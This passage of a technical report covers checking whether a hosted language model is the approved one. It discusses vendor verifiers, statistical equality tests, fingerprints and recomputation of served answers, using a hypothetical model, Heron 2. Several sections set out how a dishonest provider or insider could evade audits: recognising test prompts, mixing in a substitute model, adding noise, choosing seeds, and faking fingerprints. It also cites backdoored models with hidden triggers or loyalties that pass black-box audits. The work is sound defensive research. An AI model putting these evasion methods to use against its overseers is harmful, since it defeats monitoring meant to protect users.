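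OpenAI began investigating another possible fault on 27 October 2026 and reported it in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). The first notice listed three affected API services but gave no cause.

### The same Kimi weights on different hosts

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many companies host them. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares these hosts with the developer's own service. It sends each the same 4,000 requests and examines the tool calls, which are structured instructions from the model to an outside program such as a search engine.

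The first measure is how well a host agrees with Moonshot's service about when to call a tool. If both call one on $a$ requests and only one of them does so on $b$ requests, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + b}$$

The second measure is the share of a host's tool calls that have the correct format. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025 for the version called Kimi K2 0905:

| Service | Agreement with Moonshot ($F_1$) | Tool calls | Correct format |
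|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | – | 1,274 | 100% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Together's copy called tools at about the right times but often got the format wrong, while Groq's always used the correct format but was less accurate about when to call them. A newer model, Kimi K2 Thinking, made 3,657 tool calls when hosted by Chutes and 1,958 when hosted by Moonshot.

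Results from Moonshot's own API also vary between runs. When Moonshot repeated the test on it, agreement averaged 84 per cent for K2 0905 and 76 per cent for K2 Thinking, so Moonshot set the pass marks at 80 and 73 per cent. Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests, but it has published the testing program and half of the requests, so others can check its results.

A low score doesn't show whether a host has quantised the model, used a faulty template or changed something else. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how one engineer found the causes of one low score. He ran the published K2 0905 weights on vLLM and got 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service in an earlier test.

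The main cause was a missing marker that tells the model to begin its reply. Kimi's chat template could add the marker if the serving program asked for it, but the template's code didn't list that option. vLLM ignores unlisted options for security reasons, so it silently left the marker out. The template also mishandled empty messages and inserted stray programming code into the prompt. Finally, vLLM rejected some valid tool calls because their labels differed slightly from the form it expected.

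After Moonshot corrected the template, successful calls rose to 1,007. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools not listed in the request. Moonshot's service prevents these by restricting which tokens the model can produce, and vLLM had no equivalent at the time. Checking the hash of the original template would not have revealed the fault, because the engineer was using the file Moonshot had published.

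Moonshot released a broader set of tests in 2026. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong sampling settings caused a significant share of the unusual benchmark scores that users reported. The new tests first check that a host enforces the right settings, then test the model on images, long answers and coding as well as tool calls. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is easily practical for a hosting company but not for many users.

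### How to investigate a mismatch

An investigator should start with the checks that rule out the most causes and move towards the harder ones. For Heron 2, the order would be:

1. **Confirm the hashes and the model that answered.** The investigator compares the weights, template, prompt and adapters on the server with the approved manifest, then checks the request logs for rerouting. A mismatch may turn out to be a recorded update. In October 2026, OpenAI replaced one version of GPT-6 Luna with another under the same name. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), answers to a set of health questions became 12 per cent shorter, and the score on the harder questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8. No amount of searching for a serving fault would have explained that change.

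2. **Replay the requests on a reference machine.** This machine runs the approved weights with the software and settings used in the evaluation. The investigator should send it the exact tokens that the production model received, because two prompts can look alike on screen and still contain different tokens. If the reference machine gives the same strange answers, the cause is probably in the weights or the input. If it doesn't, the cause is probably in the serving stack.

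3. **Change one component at a time.** The engineer working with vLLM built the prompt himself and sent it directly to the model, bypassing vLLM's handling of the template. Most of the failures disappeared, so he knew where to look. For Claude Code, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one by one and measured the effect of each.

4. **Compare regions and hardware.** Running the same test on each type of processor and in each data centre can expose a fault that affects only some servers. The results need to stay separate, because an average would hide a small group of bad machines.

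OpenAI took a similar approach after complaints about Codex, its coding agent, as *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes. The team made all OpenAI employees use the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 optional settings to narrow the possible causes. It also compared the tokens that versions of the software from several months had sent to the model, and found two extra line breaks, which proved harmless.

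OpenAI found several small problems and no single large one. Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI stopped using. A fault in the software that limits which tokens the model can produce had also made some answers switch language mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions.

Changing one component at a time can fail to find the cause when faults interact. Anthropic's workaround hid the compiler fault until someone removed the workaround, and turning on debugging tools could make the fault disappear. Investigators should therefore also try restoring a whole earlier configuration and then reintroducing the changes in their original order.

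### How noise hides a malicious change

Innocent variation matters for security because it can hide a malicious change that is no larger. Moonshot's pass mark for K2 0905 is four points below the average for its own service, so a host could lower the model's agreement by up to four points from that average and still pass.

Asking more questions helps only up to a point. Suppose an auditor compares Heron 2's test score with a well-established reference score. The smallest fall that the auditor has an 80 per cent chance of detecting, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, is roughly

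$$\delta \approx 2.5\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{m}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions and $m$ is the number of servers or restarts over which the auditor spreads them. $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_r$ measure how much results vary between questions and between servers or restarts. If the model usually gets 80 per cent right, $\sigma_q$ is 40 points. With 10,000 questions on one server and a $\sigma_r$ of one point, the auditor can reliably detect a fall of about 2.7 points. Even an unlimited number of questions would reduce this only to 2.5. Spreading the 10,000 questions over 16 servers reduces it to about 1.2. Statistical tests can allow for this variation, but they can't detect a change smaller than the variation left after averaging.

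An insider could hide a malicious change by keeping it small or confining it to rare requests. They could also make the service noisier, for example by leaving faulty hardware in use, so that the auditor has to accept larger differences from the reviewed model.

When accidental faults are common, an attack also takes longer to notice. Anthropic's misrouting began on 5 August 2025, but the company didn't open an investigation until late August because the first complaints looked like ordinary variation. A deliberate change with similar symptoms could have gone unexplained for just as long. Serving Heron 2 on fewer types of hardware, with fewer optional settings and a fixed order of arithmetic, would make it slower or more expensive to run, but its behavior would vary less, so a malicious change would be easier to detect.

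## Testing a served model through its answers alone

Most users of a hosted model can only send it prompts and read its answers. A customer who suspects that the hypothetical Heron 2 has changed therefore has to compare its answers with answers known to come from the approved model. Comparing single answers doesn't work. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several hosting services with random sampling switched off. No answer exactly matched the one from their own copy of the same model, probably because of differences in rounding and serving software.

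The auditor instead collects many answers from the service and many from a trusted reference, and asks whether both sets could have come from one distribution. A test of this question has two error rates that matter:

- The *false alarm rate* is the probability of flagging a service that really does run the reference model. The auditor fixes it in advance, usually at 1 or 5 per cent.
- The *power* is the probability of flagging a service that runs something else. It depends on the substitute, on the share of requests the substitute answers, and on how many prompts the auditor sends.

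A pass means little if the test had low power against the change that worries the auditor.

The source of the reference answers also limits what a test can show. For an openly available model, anyone can produce these answers by running their own copy. For a closed model, the auditor needs answers from the developer's own service or answers saved during the safety review. Comparing a reseller's answers with the developer's can reveal that the reseller has swapped the model, but not that the developer is serving the wrong one. An evaluator who wants to check Heron 2 after its release should therefore save reference answers while testing it.

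### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the problem in the form that most later work uses. Their test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. It averages this count over pairs of reference answers ($\bar{k}_R$), pairs of answers from the service ($\bar{k}_S$), and mixed pairs ($\bar{k}_{RS}$). The distance between the two sets is

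$$D = \bar{k}_R + \bar{k}_S - 2\,\bar{k}_{RS}$$

Suppose the reference answers are "cat" and "car", and the service's are "dog" and "dot". Each pair agrees at two positions. Of the four mixed pairs, only "cat" and "dot" agree, at one position, so the mixed pairs average 0.25 and $D = 2 + 2 - 0.5 = 3.5$. If one model had written all the answers, the three averages would be about equal and $D$ would be close to zero.

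To find out how large $D$ could be by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers at random between the two sets, recalculating $D$ each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the auditor flags the service.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia. Their test's median power to detect quantised and watermarked models was 77.4 per cent. The test detected a small amount of fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was computer code and the prompts were not. It always detected a swap between two models, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where its power was about 75 per cent.

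They then audited 31 endpoints, each a Llama model offered by one company, in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company. One audit with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

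These results are now more than two years old, and they didn't show why the 11 endpoints differed. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B endpoint, for example, may have been serving a different model, or the right model at a lower temperature. Its answers were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were, but they were also less varied than the reference answers, which a lower temperature would explain.

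A missing space can cause a false alarm. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that the character-matching test flagged Hugging Face's copy of a Mistral model in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When they put the space back, the test flagged the service in only 21 per cent of trials.

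### Tests that use ranks, probabilities or single words

Zhu and colleagues proposed a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. For each prompt, the auditor generates 100 answers with a local copy of the model, then uses that copy to score all 101 answers by where each token ranks in its list of likely next tokens. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ordering of the 101 scores. Over 100 prompts, its positions should spread evenly, and a cluster of high or low positions suggests a different model. Because the auditor never sends the service the same prompt twice, the requests can look like ordinary use.

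The test's score is its average power, meaning how often it detects a substitute model, averaged as the share of requests answered by the substitute rises from zero to 100 per cent. For three models with 3 to 9 billion weights, the test scored 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit copies but only 0.05 to 0.13 against 8-bit copies. A test that flagged services at random 5 per cent of the time would score 0.05, so this one barely detected 8-bit quantisation. On the two larger models, it scored 0.86 to 0.90 against hidden system prompts that encouraged harmful answers. The test needs the model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model.

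Some services return *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. An auditor can learn much more from these than from the text. Suppose a change to Heron 2 raises the probability of a token from 30 to 31 per cent. An auditor would need about 33,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it to detect the difference by counting how often the token appears. With log-probabilities, the auditor can read both values directly and only has to average out the rounding noise.

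In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues describe a monitor that requests one token at a time and compares the average log-probability of each token over time. They report that it can detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. But in March 2025, four of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues listed, including Anthropic's, returned no log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect changes from the text of the first output token alone, which would also work on those services.

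Both methods compare a service's answers with its own earlier answers, so they work for closed models. But a service that ran the wrong model from the first day would pass.

In *One Token Is Enough* (July 2026), Bruckner asked models questions such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". Language models are poor at choosing at random, and each favours different answers. Bruckner put ten such tasks to 165 models in four languages, usually 30 times each, at a total cost of $34.44, and used the frequencies of each model's answers as its fingerprint.

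The full set of questions wrongly rejected 7.3 per cent of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3 per cent of substitutes, with the acceptance threshold set to make the two error rates equal. With about 120 one-token requests, both rates were 10.6 per cent. These error rates are low enough for screening but too high to support an accusation. If 50 of 1,000 services were running substitutes, an auditor using the full set would catch about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 69 genuine services.

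False alarms could also be more frequent in practice, because Bruckner tested genuine models by comparing two halves of the same sample. When two companies hosted the same model, 10 of 34 pairs differed by more than the range seen for different models. The method also excludes models that always reason before answering, as many frontier models now do.

Fingerprints are more useful where substitution is blatant. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. They found 17 services, used in 187 academic papers, and audited 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven of the endpoints failed a fingerprint check. On medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84 per cent right through Google's service and about 37 per cent through the resellers.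 Scores for harmful answers ranged from below the official model's to nearly twice as high, so a safety researcher relying on these services could have reached the wrong conclusion about the named model. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint can't prove which model is running, and that a service that passes once may change later.

### Allowing for every legitimate configuration

Any test against a single reference configuration can wrongly flag an honest provider that has changed an authorised setting, such as the temperature or the reasoning mode.

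*CertClaim*, from November 2026, tested six existing methods on an honest coding service running Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that its developer or common practice allows. Each method wrongly flagged the service in at least one configuration. Three methods, including those of Gao and Zhu, flagged it in every audit with reasoning off.

When auditors compared honest services with only the default configuration, the false alarm rate rose from 23.7 to 37 per cent as they went from one batch of coding tasks to four. More data makes real differences easier to detect, but the test cannot distinguish authorised differences from unauthorised ones.

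Tolerating larger differences does not help either. Three authorised configurations changed the agent's behaviour more than three altered versions of the model did. A tolerance wide enough to pass every authorised configuration failed to detect any of the altered versions, including one that had lost its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

The newest methods therefore test the service against a set $C$ of legitimate configurations. The hypothesis becomes

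$$H_0:\; P_S = P_{M,c} \;\text{ for some } c \in C$$

where $P_S$ is the distribution of the service's answers and $P_{M,c}$ is that of the claimed model $M$ in configuration $c$. The auditor calculates a p-value $p_c$ for each configuration and flags the service only if $\max_c p_c \le \alpha$. An honest service uses one of these configurations, and its p-value for that one falls to $\alpha$ or below with probability at most $\alpha$. The false alarm rate therefore stays within the limit however different the configurations are. The price is lower power, because a substitute passes if it resembles the model in any one of them.

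*API-TAIL* (2026), published by TokenRhythm Technologies in October, looks for a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. It sends 200 different prompts and scores each answer with a local copy of the claimed model:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$ under the local copy (minus the log of its probability), and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of surprisal at that position under the local copy's probabilities. A legitimate change of settings tends to shift the scores of all the answers together. The method removes that shift by finding the temperature at which the scores are centred on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the service if there are more than the legitimate configurations would normally produce.

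On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. The table gives the audit's power to detect a substitute that answered 10 per cent of requests for Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute | Answers of up to 30 tokens, fixed settings | Answers of up to 400 tokens, default settings |
|---|---|---|
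| Previous release, hosted by another company | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, on its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The zero for the previous release is the most worrying result, because a developer that wanted to return to an older version without telling anyone would make much the same substitution. The previous release is the same size as the claimed model, and doubling the number of requests didn't help. When the previous release answered a quarter of the requests, the power was still only 7 per cent.

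With the same allowance for legitimate settings, the tests of Gao and Zhu had no power against 10 per cent substitution in the short-answer trials. *TokenRhythm* adapted both tests itself, so their creators might have got better results, but other evidence also suggests that a single kind of test isn't enough. When *CertClaim* recalibrated Gao's test for every authorised configuration, the test distinguished every substitute from the original for five closed models, but did worse than chance on the Qwen model that no longer refused requests.

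*CertClaim* combines several kinds of evidence, such as how the agent carries out coding tasks and how the model answers separate questions. It requires all the evidence to fit a single authorised configuration. Otherwise, a substitute could pass one test by resembling the claimed model with reasoning on, and another by resembling it with reasoning off. In trials with eight claimed models, *CertClaim* ranked a substitute as more suspicious than an honest service over 99 per cent of the time on average, while no earlier method reached 77 per cent.

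The auditor needs a complete list of authorised configurations, which Heron 2's release manifests could supply. A provider could weaken the test by having many configurations approved, since each one gives a substitute another chance to pass. For closed models, the reference answers also come from the developer's service, so the method has the same blind spot as other tests that rely on that service.

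### Providers that try to pass

A dishonest provider can also adapt to the audit, and Cai and colleagues tested several ways of doing so. The provider can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. It can use a system prompt to supply a false name in case auditors ask the model what it is. It can also use a substitute model for only some requests. When 8-bit copies of two 70-billion-weight Llama models answered 20 per cent of requests, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one.

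Mixing works well against tests that compare averages. If a substitute answers a fraction $\rho$ of requests, the average shifts by only $\rho$ times as much as in a full swap, so the auditor needs about $1/\rho^2$ times as many answers, or 100 times as many for 10 per cent substitution. Counting individual odd answers, as API-TAIL does, avoids much of this increase when the substitute's answers are odd enough to stand out.

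*Trust from afar*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested altered versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Whether auditors detected an alteration depended more on which prompts they chose than on the kind of alteration. One version gave the unaltered model's answers to prompts made of repeated tokens, but a single prompt of a mixed kind exposed it. No statistical test can rule out that a provider switches models whenever it recognises an audit, so the paper proposes attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each answer.

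A cooperative provider can make the audit easier. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, train a model to favour certain words in the summary of its reasoning. The auditor, who alone knows the words, can check for them later without access to the provider's systems. However, this verifies only the summary, so a provider could still have a different model write the answer.

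### Rare changes

Suppose someone alters Heron 2 so that it behaves differently on one prompt in 100,000. The chance that $n$ random prompts include at least one of these is

$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-5}\right)^n$$

With 10,000 prompts, the chance is about 9.5 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the auditor needs about 300,000.

The auditor also has to notice the altered answer. If unaltered answers followed the normal curve, about 400 out of 300,000 would score above 3 on API-TAIL's scale by chance, give or take 20. Three altered answers would not stand out among them. A person or another model would have to read the answers and recognise that something was wrong, but an altered answer might look reasonable on its own.

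A wholesale swap is much easier to catch, because every answer provides some evidence of it. Even when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered only 5 per cent of requests, about ten in 200, *API-TAIL* detected it 56 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the claimed model and the settings. But if a swap affects only one customer, an auditor using a different account will never receive an answer from the substitute, however many prompts they send.

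A good guess about what triggers a rare behaviour is more useful for detecting it than a large sample. In *Trust from afar*, a model with a hidden trigger passed every ordinary set of prompts but failed on the first prompt designed with the trigger in mind. Auditors often won't know what to look for, though. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits based on models' answers largely failed to detect narrow hidden loyalties trained into openly available models.

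### A monitoring schedule

An outside evaluator could monitor Heron 2 with three kinds of prompt, since each makes up for a weakness in the others.

- **Fixed prompts, every hour.** The evaluator sends the same short questions each time and compares one-token answers, or log-probabilities if the developer provides them. Repeating the questions removes the variation between questions, so small changes show up sooner. The developer will eventually be able to recognise these prompts.
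- **Fresh secret prompts, every week.** The evaluator sends about 200 prompts that the developer has never seen and doesn't use them again. Some should concern the subjects that an attacker would be most likely to target, such as elections, weapons or the developer itself.
- **Ordinary-looking traffic, at irregular times.** These prompts resemble real users' requests and come from ordinary accounts in several regions. Customers who fear that someone might single them out can volunteer to send some from their own accounts.

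The secret prompts need reference answers, and after release the evaluator may no longer have a trusted copy of Heron 2 to produce them. The evaluator should therefore write the prompts before release and record the approved model's answers under each authorised configuration. A year of weekly tests would use 10,400 prompts, so ten reference answers to each would make 104,000 per configuration, which a script can collect. If the developer later authorises a new configuration, the evaluator needs new reference answers, preferably from a machine that can attest to running the approved weights.

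Frequent tests also need a stricter threshold. An hourly test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year, while a rate of 0.01 per cent would produce about one. A stricter threshold also makes the test less likely to detect a different model. The evaluator can recover some of that lost power by running a larger test with unused prompts whenever the service fails a looser threshold, and raising an alarm only if it fails the larger test too.

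The evaluator should keep the three sets of results separate. If Heron 2 passes on the fixed prompts but fails on comparable questions from ordinary accounts, the developer may be recognising the audit and switching models. It may instead be applying different filters to different accounts, so the evaluator should ask for the manifest used to serve each account before accusing the developer of switching models.

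## Recomputing served answers with the approved weights

A provider can't cheat by recognising test questions, a tactic Bruckner calls filtering, if the auditor uses answers that real users have already received. Someone who holds the approved weights can take a random sample of those answers, run them through a trusted copy of the model, and check whether that copy would have produced the same tokens.

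For the hypothetical Heron 2, the developer's security team or an outside evaluator working on the developer's premises could recompute served answers with the approved weights. Customers can't, because they don't have the weights.

### The procedure

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a design in which the gateway that passes messages between users and the model keeps a log, and a separate machine checks a sample of it. They designed it mainly to stop intruders from stealing weights, but it can also test whether a served model is the approved one. For Heron 2, the steps would be:

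1. The gateway records each user's message, the answer, the sampling settings, the random seed and the identifier of the release manifest.
2. The checker secretly picks a random sample of answers that users have already received.
3. The checking machine loads the approved files, rebuilds the full prompt from the user's message and the approved template, and reads the prompt and answer in one pass.
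4. It scores each token by how far the token is from the one the approved model would have picked.
5. It combines the scores and raises an alarm if the total is higher than known-good machines produce.

If the developer serves an approved 4-bit version of Heron 2, the checking machine has to use that version too.

A model writes an answer one token at a time. The checker already has the whole answer, so it can compute the probabilities at every position at once. Checking typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as writing. It also stops harmless rounding differences from spreading to later tokens, because the checker scores each token given the earlier tokens the user received.

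### Why the seed leaves few possible tokens

The software's random choices come from a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can regenerate the same random numbers. In a common method called Gumbel-max sampling, the software adds a random number $g_i$ to the model's raw score $\ell_i$ for each possible token $i$. It then picks the token with the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Here is an example with three possible tokens and a temperature of 1:

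| Token | Probability | Raw score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 46% | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| blue | 37% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| green | 17% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Without the seed, an auditor would find any of the three plausible, but only "blue" is consistent with the seed. Numerical noise might shift each total by a few hundredths, which is too little to close the gap of 0.9 between "blue" and "red". If the random number for "blue" had been 0.51, the totals for "blue" and "red" would have been 2.31 and 2.30, and an honest server might have returned either, but not "green".

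Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use this gap as the score for a served token $t$:

$$s = \min\big(\max_i z_i - z_t,\; \Delta\big)$$

The cap $\Delta$ stops a few extreme tokens from dominating the average. In the first example, "blue" scores 0, "red" 0.9 and "green" 2.0. More than 98 per cent of tokens in the honest runs matched exactly.

Without the seed, the checker can only measure how surprising an answer is on average. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a provider could adjust a 4-bit model's temperature until this average matched the original model's. Checking the average then did little better than guessing, but the score based on the seed still detected the 4-bit model.

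### How small a change the test can detect

Karvonen and colleagues tested three openly available models with 8 to 30 billion weights, generating about a million tokens in each configuration. The table shows how well the average score separated altered from honest batches for the hardest of the three, Qwen3-30B-A3B, at false alarm rates below 1 per cent. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means guessing. The honest runs came from several hardware set-ups.

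| Change | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The test failed to detect the small temperature change because correctly configured machines of different types already differed from each other by more than the change caused. When the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider, it reliably detected even this change within a few thousand tokens.

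Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a fault in which the software picked 1 per cent of tokens at random from the model's top candidates. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score did not detect the subtlest version, in which the software chose between the top two. Counting only the largest gaps separated faulty from honest batches perfectly at 10,000 tokens. A checker should therefore calculate both statistics.

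Recomputation could probably also have exposed Anthropic's 2025 compiler fault, which made the software drop the most probable token. But a checking machine using the same compiler might have made the same mistakes. A developer with two checking machines could run software identical to the deployed system's on one, which makes the test more sensitive to small changes, and different software on the other, which can reveal faults that identical machines share.

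None of these experiments included a fine-tuned substitute, which is the most likely form of a deliberate swap. A model altered to misbehave only on rare requests might produce nearly the same tokens as the original on all other requests, so recomputing those answers would do little to reveal the swap.

Outsiders can use a simpler version of the test on openly available models by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the seed irrelevant. Karvonen and colleagues tried this in November 2025 on five services offering Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit model, and Silicon Flow's resembled those of the 8-bit copy it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. Because the auditor sends the prompts and sets the temperature to zero, a dishonest provider could pass by running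 the right model only for requests at that temperature.

### Compact fingerprints of the model's internal state

Tokens provide limited evidence, because two different models often pick the same token. A server can provide more evidence by saving some of its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Saving all of them would take too much space, so *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens.

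The server takes the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer, since rounding affects large values least, and encodes them as a polynomial. The checker recomputes the activations and counts how many of the 128 have a different exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. It rejects the answer if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

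Ong and colleagues tested this on models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Honest runs on different processors and software differed in at most 28 exponents. Adding a short instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67, and using a different model changed at least 125. Making the fingerprints took 0.26 milliseconds per token.

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no misses, but they chose the thresholds after analysing the same measurements, so the error rates could be higher on new data. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit models, and expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect than a different model.

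Karvonen and colleagues instead compress the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix. For the same accuracy, their fingerprints need 25 to 75 per cent less data than TOPLOC's. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers detected 4-bit weights within four tokens and 8-bit storage of intermediate results within about 16.

Someone who deliberately swaps the model could still produce a valid fingerprint by having the substitute write the answer and then running the approved model over the finished text. The extra computation would reduce the savings of a provider trying to cut costs, but it would probably not deter an intruder who wants users to receive altered answers. The seed-based score would expose such answers, because the approved model would not have picked those tokens with that seed.

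TOPLOC has had some practical use. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used it to check work done on computers the organisers didn't trust. The computers' operators were paid for valid work and penalised for invalid work. The organisers could limit their checks to a random sample because the operators didn't know in advance which work would be checked.

### Setting the alarm

An alarm that went off at the first mismatched token would raise too many false alarms to be useful. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 per cent of honest answers, depending on the model. They also tried an alarm triggered by a single token that looked improbable by two measures, but it went off in at least 98 per cent of simulated honest streams of 250 answers.

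Their own method accumulates evidence over many answers. First, the checker uses honest answers to estimate how often an answer contains a mismatch with a large gap. Suppose the rate is at most 10 per cent. The evidence starts at 1, and in a simplified version of the method the checker multiplies it by 3.7 after each answer with such a mismatch and by 0.7 after each answer without one. For an honest service at that rate, the average multiplier is

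$$0.1 \times 3.7 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = 1$$

so the evidence has no tendency to grow on average. The checker raises an alarm if the evidence reaches 200. For an honest service, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring continues. If the rate of large mismatches rose to 50 per cent, the evidence would typically reach 200 after about 11 answers.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5 per cent for errors in the estimated rate, which brings the limit on false alarms to 1 per cent. The method raised no false alarms in their simulated honest streams. The limit holds only while the mix of prompts and the serving software stay as they were when the checker measured the honest rate. After an authorised software update, the developer has to measure that rate again.

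### How many answers to recompute

Suppose someone sends 0.1 per cent of Heron 2's requests to a substitute. The number of randomly chosen answers needed for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the substitute is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000$$

The checker needs about $3/p$ answers, where $p$ is the share of requests diverted and is small. The total number of requests doesn't matter, so 3,000 answers are enough whether the service handles a million requests a day or a billion. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that generating text costs a few dollars per million tokens. At that price, recomputing 3,000 answers of 500 tokens would cost less than $10, excluding the cost of processing long prompts.

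This calculation assumes that the checker recognises every substitute answer in the sample. If it recognises only half of them, it needs about 6,000 answers. A 4-bit copy would be even harder to find, because a single 300-token answer doesn't always reveal it.

The checker also has to score each answer separately, because three substitutes among 3,000 answers would barely change the average. With a 1 per cent false alarm rate per answer, the checker would flag about 30 honest answers along with those three. Lowering the rate to 1 in 30,000 would cut false alarms to about one in every ten samples of this size, but the checker would need a very large set of honest answers to set the threshold that precisely.

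Recomputation needs as many answers as sending test prompts does to detect very rare changes. However, it can use real traffic, which may include triggers that no auditor would think of, and comparing served answers with the approved copy's can reveal an altered answer even if it looks reasonable to a human reader.

Random sampling is inefficient if an intruder has altered only one replica of the model. With 400 replicas handling equal traffic, the checker would need about 1,200 random answers for a 95 per cent chance of including one from the altered replica. Taking one answer from each replica would guarantee its inclusion with 400. The developer should also sample answers served to each customer, in case someone has targeted one customer. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that no single way of grouping the results suits every attack.

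### Protecting the log, the checker and users' data

Rinberg and colleagues assume a log that reveals any tampering, an uncompromised checking machine and a secret random sample. Their experiments tested the scoring but not these safeguards.

The serving team must not be able to edit the log. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the server sends a hash of its random value and the model's raw scores along with each answer. If an auditor later picks that answer, the server can't produce different values that match the hash.

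In that design, the server chooses the random value itself. In a seed-based test, an intruder could exploit this by trying seeds until one made a false answer pass. If the approved model gives "no" a 5 per cent probability, about one seed in 20 will produce it. This would take far too many attempts for long answers, but short ones would be easy to fake. The gateway should therefore assign the seed before the server starts to answer.

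The log must also cover everything that affects the choice of tokens. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a method for checking answers produced this way but haven't tested it. The server would have to record how it chose each token, and a dishonest server could falsify that record.

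No one who can alter the serving machines should have access to the checker, the machine that recomputes the answers, or to the list of sampled answers. The checker can work slowly, so the developer can keep it almost entirely disconnected from other systems. If the developer suspects a break-in, it can run the checker using code saved before the intruder arrived. Hardware attestation could show an outside evaluator which weights the checker loaded.

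**Users' messages.** The log holds a second copy of users' private conversations, which gives thieves another target. The gateway can encrypt each entry so that only the checking machine can read it, and that machine can release the scores without the text and then delete the entry. For customers whose contracts forbid storage, the machine can recompute a sample of answers immediately and keep only the scores. Leaving those customers out would be simpler, but an insider could then swap the model for them alone.

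Staff may need to read an answer to find out why it failed the test, and privacy rules have already slowed one such investigation at Anthropic. The developer could first replay the request automatically on several known-good machines, which would rule out many hardware faults. If the answer still fails, the developer could then ask the customer's permission to read it.

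## Comparing the weights and internal representations of two versions

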